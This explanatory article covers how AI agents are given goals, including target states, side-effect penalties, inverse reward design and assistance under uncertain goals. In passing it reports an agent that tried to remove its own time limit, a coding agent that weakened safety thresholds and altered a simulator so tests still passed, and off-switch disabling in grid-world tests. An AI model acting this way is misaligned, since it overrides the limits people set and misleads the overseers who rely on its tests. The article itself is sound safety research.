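Real systems have taken objectionable routes too. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research assistant, given a strict time limit, that tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of completing its task.

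### How much would the user have to specify?

Yudkowsky argued informally that a safe wish must contain a great deal of information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum amount under stated assumptions. A target-state reward is what they call a consequentialist objective, one that scores only the outcome and not the actions that produced it.

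They define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the best result an agent can achieve with no information about the world or the user's wishes. Their example is a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there harmlessly. The second is the best result from a highly capable agent whose objective is unrelated to the user's wishes. In the cases that concern them, the second result is much worse than the first, because the agent would competently rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary aim. An expected result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two.

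To keep a fully informed agent above the threshold, its objective must contain at least

(1/p) · D(V‖v)

bits of information about what the user wants. Here v is the average value of optimising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation, and

D(V‖v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

This factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the worlds a capable agent might be in, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. Let p be the highest of these probabilities. When p is small, every outcome is likely to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify many safe alternatives, roughly 1/p of them.

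For example, if V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare as well as hard to attain.

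The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about any other. But a user who likes a room with twelve chairs almost certainly likes it with eleven. A second version of the theorem lets groups of outcomes share a value and assumes independence only between groups. Marklund and colleagues say that even this is unlikely to hold exactly, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

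The bound is weak if an agent can reliably bring about some complete outcome. With p at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, it requires only 2.6 bits. So the theorem doesn't show that it's catastrophic to name one reachable target that covers everything the user cares about. A picture of the meeting room doesn't cover the café or the visitor, so many different outcomes match it equally well.

Their example of such a gap is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could fix this once they noticed it, just as the man in the wheelchair could forbid explosions, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

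Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability can help. Let P₀ be a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a distribution P over policies that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀).

A small λ keeps the agent close to P₀, much as a quantilizer stays close to ordinary human behaviour. However small the limit on information, some proxy within that limit and some λ do better than the uninformed policies, provided that some of those policies may turn out better than others. The theorem gives no method for finding them. No theorem yet supports the other remedy, which is to let the agent keep learning what the user wants.

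### Protecting things without listing them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. If the office starts with four chairs in the café and six in storage, an agent that leaves the café alone can still put six in the meeting room, for a utility of 4.45. If all ten start in the café, the agent can't move any. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make an agent protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

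They also consider letting the user change the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before she can react, and her safest instruction is to switch it off immediately. But if the agent never wastes resources and works slowly enough, she can keep gaining by naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

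(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which measures how much utility a little more of the resource would buy. With one chair in the meeting room and nine in the café, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.17, so she asks for more chairs in the meeting room. At five each they are equal, and she stops. A user who has to submit one target at the start can't make these corrections.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to do other things. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could earn under the i-th one after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

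R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking the café chairs reduces one of them to 4. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/20 ≈ 0.2. If reaching the target is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.996, a harmless detour of ten steps lowers that value by about 0.04, so the agent takes the detour if there is one and otherwise breaks the chairs, since reaching the target is worth more than the penalty.

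The method was tested in five small grid worlds, using random auxiliary rewards. The comparison included relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. One version of the new method learned without a model of the world, and another used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | New method, no model | New method, perfect model |
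|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be broken | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

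As few as five random rewards prevented side effects. This supports the idea that many aims depend on the same things, so preserving the ability to pursue some tends to preserve the ability to pursue others. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability, combined with their other design choices, would also pass every test, so the results don't show that random rewards are better than reachability.

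The off-switch test shows how the penalty can miss delayed effects. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, it finds little difference, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while switched on, the measured change is 1, although the full effect of avoiding shutdown is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Looking further ahead solves this problem but requires an accurate model.

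An agent's behavior also depends on what it compares the world with. An agent that compares the world with its starting state may try to stop ordinary changes, and one such agent blocked the pallet. An agent that compares it with a world in which it never acted may rescue the vase, collect its reward and put the vase back on the conveyor belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. In their tests, a λ above 1 also stopped agents from ending an episode at the goal, because ending it removed every other option and made arrival worth 1 − λ.

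A goal-conditioned agent might be able to calculate this penalty with little extra work, because it has already learned how well it can reach other targets. Turner and colleagues didn't test such an agent. The penalty would also do little to prevent harm that has no lasting effect. In their test with a person, contact removes the person from the grid, but knocking over a visitor who then gets up may leave the agent's future abilities unchanged.

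Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method has no principled way to choose λ. They adapt it to language-model agents by adjusting λ after each observed result. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that could harm an absent team. Penalising such harm reduced its rate from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent among favours designed as traps, but agents also granted fewer favours (70.5 per cent, down from 77.5). Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents find safer ways to do favours instead of refusing them. Both methods relied on somebody identifying the harm, a requirement that random auxiliary rewards are meant to avoid.

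### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world usable. After the agent finishes its current task, the program draws a future task i at random and imagines the agent attempting it. If the agent would complete it at time step tᵢ, it receives γ to the power tᵢ, and if it would never complete it, it receives nothing. Averaging over the possible tasks gives a bonus of

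Σ F(i) · γ^tᵢ,

where F(i) is the probability of task i. If one possible task is to seat four people for lunch in the café, breaking the last four chairs loses that part of the bonus.

The bonus can also make the agent interfere with other people. If colleagues want to take the café chairs into the garden, an agent that might later have to serve lunch indoors has a reason to stop them. The paper proposes using a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, to represent what would happen by default, so that the agent isn't responsible for losses that would have happened anyway. The paper proves that, in deterministic worlds, an agent with no current task can do no better than follow the baseline, which removes the reason to interfere.

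Choosing the baseline is often difficult, and the paper leaves that problem open. For example, doing nothing is a poor baseline for an assistant halfway down the stairs with a stack of chairs. The designer also has to choose the future tasks, and if none of them involves the café, the bonus protects the café's chairs only by accident.

### Asking before changing things

An agent could ask the user which unmentioned features it may change. Turner and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that uses a whitelist of permitted changes. The method selects its questions by minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice.

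Suppose an assistant can take the café chairs in 10 minutes, move some archive boxes to reach other chairs in 15, or disturb nothing and finish in 40. It may ask the user one question and mustn't change anything without permission. If it asks about the café chairs and she refuses, it takes 40 minutes when she might have let it move the boxes and finish in 15, so the worst regret is 25 minutes. If it asks about the boxes and she refuses, it takes 40 minutes when she might have let it take the café chairs and finish in 10, so the worst regret is 30 minutes. It should therefore ask about the café chairs.

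If the agent asks questions, the user can keep a simple target and supply the missing preferences only where they affect the plan. But the agent can't ask about a feature it doesn't represent, and Turner and colleagues doubt that designers can specify every relevant constraint. Each question also takes the user's time. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* describes a difficult trade-off over how much information an assistant should seek before acting.

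Agents may not learn to ask for clarification at all. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small language-model agents on negative examples, out of concern about unrequested changes. None of the trained versions learned to ask when the contact in a new task was ambiguous. The paper concludes, as did earlier work on clarification dialogues, that agents need positive examples to learn to handle vague requests.

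## What happens when the named target is slightly wrong?

A target can also be wrong about something it does mention. The user may miscount the guests, or submit a picture from a day when the room was arranged differently. Often this matters very little. Let s be the number of chairs, let s* be the best number, and suppose that

U = 1 − |s − s*|/10.

If s* is 12 chairs and the user asks for 11, an agent that delivers exactly 11 gives her a value of 0.9 instead of 1. An error of two chairs lowers the value by 0.2. If value never changes by more than L per unit, a target that is off by e reduces it by at most L · e. If value is nearly flat around its peak, as in U = 1 − (s − s*)²/100, an error of one chair reduces it by only 0.01.

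These figures assume that the agent reaches the named state and does no damage on the way. A small error in the target causes a large loss only if value drops sharply near the target, the agent can't reach the target, or the agent's measure of closeness doesn't match what the user values.

### A target beside a sharp drop

Suppose the user wants the table as close as possible to a door that needs 90 cm to swing open, and she names a distance of 91 cm. If she had mistakenly named 89 cm, the door wouldn't open and the room would be unusable.

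If her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the table will block the door 31 per cent of the time when she aims for 91 cm. Aiming for 96 cm reduces that to about 0.1 per cent but leaves her 5 cm less space. So a user who knows where the drop is can protect herself by aiming slightly away from it. But the agent doesn't know which side of the target is dangerous. With the 7 cm tolerance that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for pushing boxes, it could leave the table at 85 cm and count that as a success.

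### A target the agent can't reach

If the user asks for fourteen chairs in a building that has only thirteen, every policy scores 0 under the all-or-nothing reward, so the reward gives the agent no guidance, as with the 100-hour battery. Yet thirteen chairs would have been worth 0.9 to her by the formula above.

A trained network's estimates are rarely all exactly zero, so in practice it will still do something, and errors in the estimates determine what. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies this in agents that set their own intermediate targets. It distinguishes targets that are permanently infeasible, because no such state exists in the agent's world, from targets that are temporarily infeasible, because the agent can't get there from where it is now. In one of the games, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before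 it meets a monster, and it can't drop either. Once it has the sword, it can't reach any state in which it has no sword. About 3 per cent of the targets one agent generated were permanently infeasible and about 5 per cent were temporarily infeasible, and the agent sometimes planned routes through them.

Hindsight relabelling helps to explain the mistake, because it gives the agent no practice at recognising states it can't reach. Zhao and colleagues added a separate evaluator that learns how many steps, D(s, g), the agent needs to get from s to g. It does this with the update

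D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state. D is 0 at the target and infinite if the episode ends anywhere else. For an impossible target, nothing ever brings the estimate down, so each update pushes it higher. The training data has to include impossible targets for this to work, so half of it came from other episodes and from the agent's own generator. Across 20 runs, agents with the evaluator chose fewer impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar maps.

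An agent loses little by rejecting an intermediate target, because it can generate another. If the user's own target is impossible, the agent has no substitute and would do best to tell her. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), language-model agents often overlook signs that a task is impossible, even when they have the option of reporting it.

Naming a set of states instead of a single one leaves more room for error. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the unreachable states from a set doesn't change the agent's chance of reaching the set. In a building with only thirteen chairs, an agent can therefore still follow an instruction to provide thirteen or fourteen, but not one to provide exactly fourteen.

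### When the nearest state is the wrong one

Designers can also reward closeness to the target. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, give the usual form,

r(s, g) = −‖s − g‖,

which is minus the distance between the current state and the target. If the target is out of reach, the agent now goes to whatever state counts as nearest. That works well for the chairs, since thirteen is the nearest number to fourteen. It can go badly wrong when a state records several different kinds of thing.

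Suppose a user wants her desk lamp at an angle of 0° and the glass on her desk intact. The state records the angle in degrees, then a 1 if the glass is intact or a 0 if it is broken, so the target is (0, 1). She took the target picture when a smaller glass stood there. The lamp can't get closer to 0° than 40° without knocking over the current glass, which the agent can't move.

| State | Lamp | Glass | Distance from the target |
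|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40° | Intact (1) | 40 |
| Two | 0° | Broken (0) | 1 |

The agent prefers the second state, so it breaks the glass to straighten the lamp. If the designers had recorded the angle in radians, the lamp would be only 0.70 from its target and the agent would leave the glass alone, although the user's wishes are the same in both cases.

The designers could multiply the difference in the glass by a weight w. In this example, the agent then spares the glass if w is above 40, but with w at 50 it would still break the glass to correct an error of 60°. If the lamp can be off by up to 180° and the user would never want the glass broken to correct the angle, w has to be above 180. Choosing such weights is most of the work of writing a reward function, which naming a target was supposed to avoid.

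None of these weights would matter if the agent could reach (0, 1) for certain, because the distance there is 0.

Another option is to measure distance by counting steps. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues point out that a state can be close to a goal in straight-line distance but many steps away, as when a wall stands between them. They train a network to estimate distance from the average number of steps between two states, counting both directions.

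Counting steps to the target doesn't help when the target is impossible, because every state is infinitely far from it. Suppose instead that the agent could get both the lamp and the glass right but runs out of time, and that the lamp moves one degree per step. If nobody can replace the glass, a state with a broken glass is infinitely far from the target, so the agent protects the glass. If there is a spare in a cupboard five steps away, the broken glass counts as a smaller fault than the lamp. The number of steps measures how hard a fault is to correct, which may have little to do with how much the user minds it.

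### How much should the target specify?

A full snapshot of the room includes details the user doesn't care about, such as the positions of the jug and the blinds. If there are twenty such details and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will match all twenty only 67 per cent of the time. It therefore fails in a third of cases, even when everything she does care about is perfect. The agent will also give up some reliability on the chairs if that makes it more reliable on the blinds.

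Zadaianchuk and colleagues describe a similar problem in scenes with several objects. When the reward depends on a single code for the whole scene, it encourages the agent to move every object into place at once. The agent had difficulty learning to do this even when given the objects' exact positions. Their own agent splits the goal image into objects and handles them one at a time, which is easier to learn. However, it still tries to reproduce every object in the image, including any that are there by accident.

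Alternatively, the designer can specify a partial target by choosing a function m that picks out the relevant features of a state, so the reward becomes −‖m(s) − g‖. The blinds then no longer affect the reward, but neither does anything else that m omits, which has the consequences described in the previous section.

Warde-Farley and colleagues tried to have agents learn for themselves which features of a goal matter. The agent receives a goal image and acts for a fixed time. A second network then uses the agent's final state to pick out the goal from a set of decoys. The agent gets a higher reward when its final state resembles the goal in the features that this network has learned to use. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned to move its submarine to the position shown in the image and to ignore the fish, which it couldn't control. Agents trained with pixel distance or other rewards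 tied to appearance didn't learn to reach goals reliably.

But what an agent can control isn't the same as what the user cares about. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, the agent matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle, which is harder to control. A user might have cared only about the pole. An assistant trained this way would also put the jug exactly where the picture shows it, because jugs are easy to move.

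*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its distance in steps from every other state. The paper proves that two pictures of the same underlying state get the same description, as long as each picture could have come from only one state. Afternoon sun on the table would therefore make no difference. But moving the jug takes steps, so a different position for the jug is a different goal. The method removes noise from the picture, but it can't remove real details that the user doesn't mind. Filtering can also remove too much. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) reports that goal codes learned from value estimates compress the noise but discard features the agent needs to act, and that they fail entirely on some tasks with several cubes.

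### What happened when researchers disturbed the picture or the goal?

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, tested agents that are given a goal image, predict the results of possible actions, and choose the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal in a learned representation. The tasks were navigating between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm. To each task they added up to eight distractors, which were moving objects that looked like the one the agent had to control or move. With eight distractors, existing methods kept only 42.0 per cent of the success rate they had with none, even though they had trained with eight.

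A new model kept 83.8 per cent. It receives a description of the task in words as well as the images, and uses the description to choose which parts of an image to represent. This suggests that a picture works better if the user can say which part of it matters. The description may not explain the whole result, because the part of the model that processes images was also trained on matched pairs of cluttered and clean scenes. The researchers edited the distractors into the images and left the tasks unchanged, so the experiment shows how clutter affects planning, not the effect of a misplaced target.

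Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found much less sensitivity in robots learning from recorded data. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, they used simulated mazes where they could calculate exact distances. They described each goal by its distance from up to 256 landmarks, then added increasing amounts of noise to those distances. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, they tried sixteen combinations of noise and learning method, and average success always stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the result with exact distances. In the most extreme case, the noise partly reversed the order of the distant goals, but success fell by only 5 or 6 points. They then replaced the distances with random numbers.

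| Description of the goal | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact distances | 30.0 |
| Learned distances | 32.2 |
| Random numbers | 31.9 |

Sakib and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn noisy descriptions of places, not whether it is brittle when given a slightly wrong one. They fixed the noise before training, so each place kept a consistent description and the agent could learn which was which. Staff can likewise learn new names for all the meeting rooms, but a user who gives the wrong name will still send them to the wrong room. An agent that learned random descriptions might be more vulnerable to a slightly garbled one, since similar numbers wouldn't mean neighbouring places, but Sakib and colleagues didn't test this. Their results are also limited to navigation with coordinates, and some of the uncertainty ranges were wider than the five-point tolerance they had set.

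Neither experiment moved the target after training and then scored the agent by what the user had meant. The usual tests of goal-conditioned agents can't detect this kind of loss, because reaching the named target counts as success.

### Treating the target as evidence

An agent might cope better with a wrong instruction if it asked why the user gave it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed this for reward functions. They assume that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and that it probably produces good behaviour in those situations. The agent should therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In their model,

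P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward would produce in the situations the designer considered. The number β describes how careful the designer is. The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn this around and work out how probable each possible true reward is, given the one it received.

The same formula can apply to a target state, although this extends their method. Suppose the user is choosing between pictures of eleven and twelve chairs, whose true values to her are 0.9 and 1. With β at 10, she picks the worse one about 27 per cent of the time. If the picture of eleven chairs had a value of 0, she would pick it about once in 22,000 times. So she makes small mistakes much more often than large ones, at least in the situation she had in mind.

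Now suppose she submits a picture of twelve chairs when she expects twelve guests. She might want twelve chairs, or one for each guest. Both wishes would have led to the same picture, so the picture gives no reason to favour either. When the two o'clock message raises the number of guests to fourteen, an agent that knows the picture is ambiguous can rely on what it already knows about meetings, or ask her.

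Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer's map contained only grass, dirt and targets, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through it. Their robot inferred that the designer's reward was not a reliable guide to lava, because any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map. It sampled possible true rewards and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava substantially less often than the literal robot, even when the designer had given it no means of recognising lava. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label each square as grass, dirt or target.

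This kind of caution could save the glass, but it protects the user only if the agent considers the right possibilities. Suppose each degree of error in the lamp is a loss of 1, and the agent considers two possible users, one for whom a broken glass is a loss of 1 and one for whom it is a loss of 1,000. Both would have submitted the same picture when both parts of it were achievable. The worst-case loss is 40 from leaving the lamp at 40° and 1,000 from breaking the glass, so the agent leaves the lamp alone. But if the agent also considers a user for whom each degree is a loss of 100 and a broken glass is a loss of 1, the worst-case loss from leaving the lamp rises to 4,000, and the agent breaks the glass.

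Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer questions. Their tests use simple rewards that are weighted sums of features, and their model of human error leaves out systematic bias. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the designer is approximately right. That would be a poor assumption about a user who always takes her pictures after the cleaners have pushed the table against the wall.

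Giving more than one instruction can help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one intended reward. Similarly, pictures from a day with eight guests and a day with twelve would show whether the user wants twelve chairs or one per guest.

### Are hand-written rewards any better?

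Defenders of target states can fairly reply that people get reward functions wrong too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a racing boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect more. How target states compare with reward functions depends on how errors in each grow.

If a written reward is off by at most ε in every final state, an agent that picks the state with the highest written reward loses at most 2ε, because the reward may be ε too high for the state it picks and ε too low for the best one. This bound grows in proportion to the error, as does the loss of L · e from a reachable target in the smooth case.

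People rarely write rewards that are nearly right everywhere, and an agent that searches widely tends to find the places where the reward is too high. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the true value of one option is 3σ higher than that of all the others. Among 100 options, the best one usually still gets the highest score. Among 10,000, another option outscores it about four times in five, because at least one is likely to be overrated by nearly 4σ. Real errors are seldom independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but for the same reason a reward that works in a small test may fail when the agent has more choices.

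This problem doesn't arise when the agent is sure to reach the target. Adding thousands of other states makes no difference, because they all score 0. But if the target is unreachable and the agent looks for the nearest state instead, the problem returns, because it is searching thousands of states for one that happens to look close.

A reward function works better when the named target is impossible, provided it is roughly right about the alternatives. If only thirteen chairs are available instead of fourteen, even a crude score for each number of chairs would make the agent bring all thirteen. A user could combine the two approaches by naming a target and adding rough scores for the agent to use only if the target proves impossible, so that mistakes in the scores would matter only then.

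## How should an agent act when the user has several possible goals?

A user may name the wrong target by mistake, or she may have no single target. Suppose again that the speaker will need either the screen or the whiteboard. What the assistant should do depends on who knows which one the speaker will need, and on when the others will find out.

The user may not have decided on a goal. If a speaker won't choose between slides and drawing until two o'clock, asking her at noon won't help, so the assistant can only prepare for both and wait for her decision. In other cases the user knows her goal but the agent doesn't, as when someone steers a robot arm towards one of three cups. The agent can learn the goal by watching her or by asking. The agent may also know the goal, but the user wants a backup in case it fails. The speaker wants to use the screen, but she also wants a usable whiteboard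 if the projector breaks. She can't tell the assistant whether it will break, and she may want the whiteboard within reach even while the slides are working.

### Why options are worth keeping

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later, like someone who books a restaurant on Monday and orders on Friday. A person has a preference for flexibility if she never ranks a set below any of its own subsets. She may even rank two sets combined above either one alone. Someone with a fixed ranking of dishes would never do that, because a longer menu is worth only as much to her as its best dish. Kreps showed that people with a preference for flexibility choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. If each possible taste k has a probability P(k), the value of a set A is

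V(A) = Σ P(k) · max over x in A of u(x, k),

where u(x, k) is what option x is worth to someone with taste k.

Suppose that the speaker will show slides with probability 0.6 and draw on the whiteboard with probability 0.4, and that the right layout is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A room set up only for the screen has an expected value of 0.6, and one set up only for the whiteboard has an expected value of 0.4. A room that can still be set up for either at two o'clock is worth 1. An agent with one target state g values a set of possible end states at 1 if it contains g and at 0 if it doesn't. For this agent, combining two sets never adds value beyond that of the better one, so it has no reason to keep any option except g.

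People sometimes want fewer options. Someone on a diet might prefer a menu without cake, and a user who has settled on a caterer may not want the assistant to keep the other quotes open. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to allow for this. It also let people choose among a richer collection of options, which makes it possible to identify an essentially unique set of future tastes from their choices, as Kreps's model could not. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, such as how much to spend and how much to save.

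### A corridor with a fork

Keeping an option open usually has a downside. In this invented maze, a four-step corridor leads from the start to a fork, and goals 1 and 2 are each two steps beyond it. A separate path leads from the start to goal 1 in five steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1. After four steps, the agent learns which goal the user wants. Until then, it assigns goal 1 probability p.

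An agent that takes the corridor reaches the fork just as the news arrives, so it needs 6 steps in total for either goal. An agent on the separate path is then one step short of goal 1. If the user wants goal 1, it needs 5 steps in total. If she wants goal 2, its quickest route is through goal 1, back to the fork and on to goal 2, which takes five more steps, for a total of 9.

| What the agent does | Cost if she wants goal 1 | Cost if she wants goal 2 | Expected cost when p is 0.6 |
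|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the corridor | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Draws a goal at random with these odds and heads for it | 5.4 | 7.8 | 6.36 |
| Takes the separate path | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Waits at the start for news | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |

The separate path is shorter on average only if 5p + 9(1 − p) is less than 6, which means p must be above 0.75. An agent with goal 1 as its target state takes that path whatever p is, because it reaches goal 1 one step sooner. The user could get the right behaviour by naming the fork as the target and a goal later. But she would have to know the maze and be available to give the second instruction, much as the user in the first section had to think of stacking six chairs against the wall.

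The same costs apply when a user wants something from a cupboard at goal 1, knows there is a spare at goal 2, and the agent learns after four steps whether the cupboard is empty. But a user who wants protection against an empty cupboard may care about more than the average cost. With p at 0.8, the separate path has an expected cost of 5.8, which is lower than the corridor's. If she needs the item within seven steps, though, the separate path misses the deadline one time in five, while the corridor always meets it. An agent that minimises expected cost will protect her from this risk only if it counts the missed deadline as part of the cost of arriving late.

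Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out a general version, in which the agent learns its true reward function at some later time. One of their examples is a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait where many likely customers are within easy reach. If the chance of learning the true reward R is the same number q at every step, the agent should act until then as if its reward in state s were

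R′(s) = (1 − q) · E[R(s)] + q · E[V_R(s)],

with future rewards discounted by (1 − q)γ. Here V_R(s) is the best total it could achieve from s once it knew R, and the averages run over the rewards it considers possible. So it should collect what is good on average while staying in places from which it could do well under many different rewards. If q is 0, only the average reward matters, since there is no point in keeping an option that the agent will never learn to use. The bonus for future tasks in the section on omitted variables is roughly the special case in which the true reward is a single target state and every state is equally likely to be the target.

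Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that values its own future abilities may stop people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it. Their formula assumes that information about the user's goal will reach the agent no matter what the agent does.

### Averaging over hidden goals

When the user knows her goal, her actions are evidence about it. Fern and Tadepalli call this a hidden-goal problem in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues describe applications ranging from sorting email to helping people with disabilities do daily chores. Finding the best action is PSPACE-complete even when the result of every action is certain, so a fast method that always works probably doesn't exist.

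Fern and Tadepalli also consider an easier setting, in which the user accepts help when it is useful and can easily ignore it otherwise. In this setting, a simple short-sighted assistant does almost as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs, a measure of how uncertain they are. This limit rises slowly with the number of goals, since the entropy is 4 bits for 16 equally likely goals and 10 bits for 1,024.

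Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed a fast approximation for robot arms that a person steers with a joystick. The robot first works out how probable each goal is. Let V_g(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal g from position x, and let Q_g(x, u) be the lowest cost if the next movement is u. The robot treats the probability that a person heading for g would make movement u as

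P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)),

so the more of a detour the movement would be, the less likely it is. Suppose the robot thinks a cup and a block are equally likely, and the user makes a movement that adds 1 to the cost of reaching the cup and nothing to the cost of reaching the block. The likelihoods are 0.37 and 1, and the probability of the cup falls to 27 per cent. The robot bases these updates on the joystick alone. If it also counted the arm's own movements, it would become surer of a goal simply because it had already started to help with it.

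It then chooses the action a with the lowest average cost,

Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a),

where b(g) is the probability of goal g. Each Q_g is the estimate of an agent that knows its goal. Javdani and colleagues computed these costs from distances, but a goal-conditioned agent learns similar values for every target during training, so in principle it could supply them all. The designers would only have to add the averaging.

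One goal can also contain several acceptable targets. A ball may have sixteen good grips, and the cost of the goal is then that of the easiest grip. This lets the robot combine a satisficing wish, for any good grip, with a hedge over which object the user wants.

*NOPA (2023)* applies a related idea to a home assistant that watches someone work and tries to help. The assistant's expected reward is the probability that the current state satisfies the person's goal, minus a penalty for the assistant's action. This combines a target distribution with a penalty for effort, which was missing when the assistant hired the van.

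### Assuming that the doubt is about to end

Averaging these costs is an approximation called hindsight optimisation. Each Q_g assumes the agent knows its goal from the next step onwards, so the average underestimates the future cost when the agent remains uncertain. In the maze, with p at 0.6, an agent that knew the goal from the start would have an average cost of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4, while an uncertain agent can do no better than 6.

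The error can change what the agent does. If the agent learned after one step along the separate path that the goal was 2, it could turn back for a total cost of 8. It actually learns this after four steps, when the total is 9. The approximation uses the lower figure, so it gives the separate path an expected cost of 5p + 8(1 − p), compared with 6 for the corridor. The agent therefore prefers the separate path when p is above two thirds, although committing to it is better only when p is above three quarters. When p is 0.7, the agent expects a cost of 5.9. The same calculation then keeps it on the path at every step, and its average cost is 6.2.

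This is still much better than committing at every value of p, and when p is between two thirds and three quarters, the mistake adds at most a third of a step. In other problems, committing early could do far more harm. The approximation also gives the agent no reason to put effort into finding out the goal, because it expects to learn the goal without any. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for a joystick, since the user's constant steering keeps providing evidence.

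*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning (2024)* compares averaging over the possible goals with picking one at random, in a game with locked doors, keys and gems. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would make another goal unreachable, averaging kept both likely goals within reach, and picking at random was less safe. But averaging depends on how well the assistant estimates the probability of each goal. In the one problem where it misjudged the probabilities, averaging failed, while picking at random sometimes led to the right help.

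### What happened when people used it

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with the averaging method and once with a more conventional system, which predicts a single goal and blends in help only when its confidence, based on how close the arm is to a target, is high enough. The averaging method could start helping immediately by moving the arm towards all three objects. With it, people finished faster and moved the joysticks less, both by statistically significant margins.

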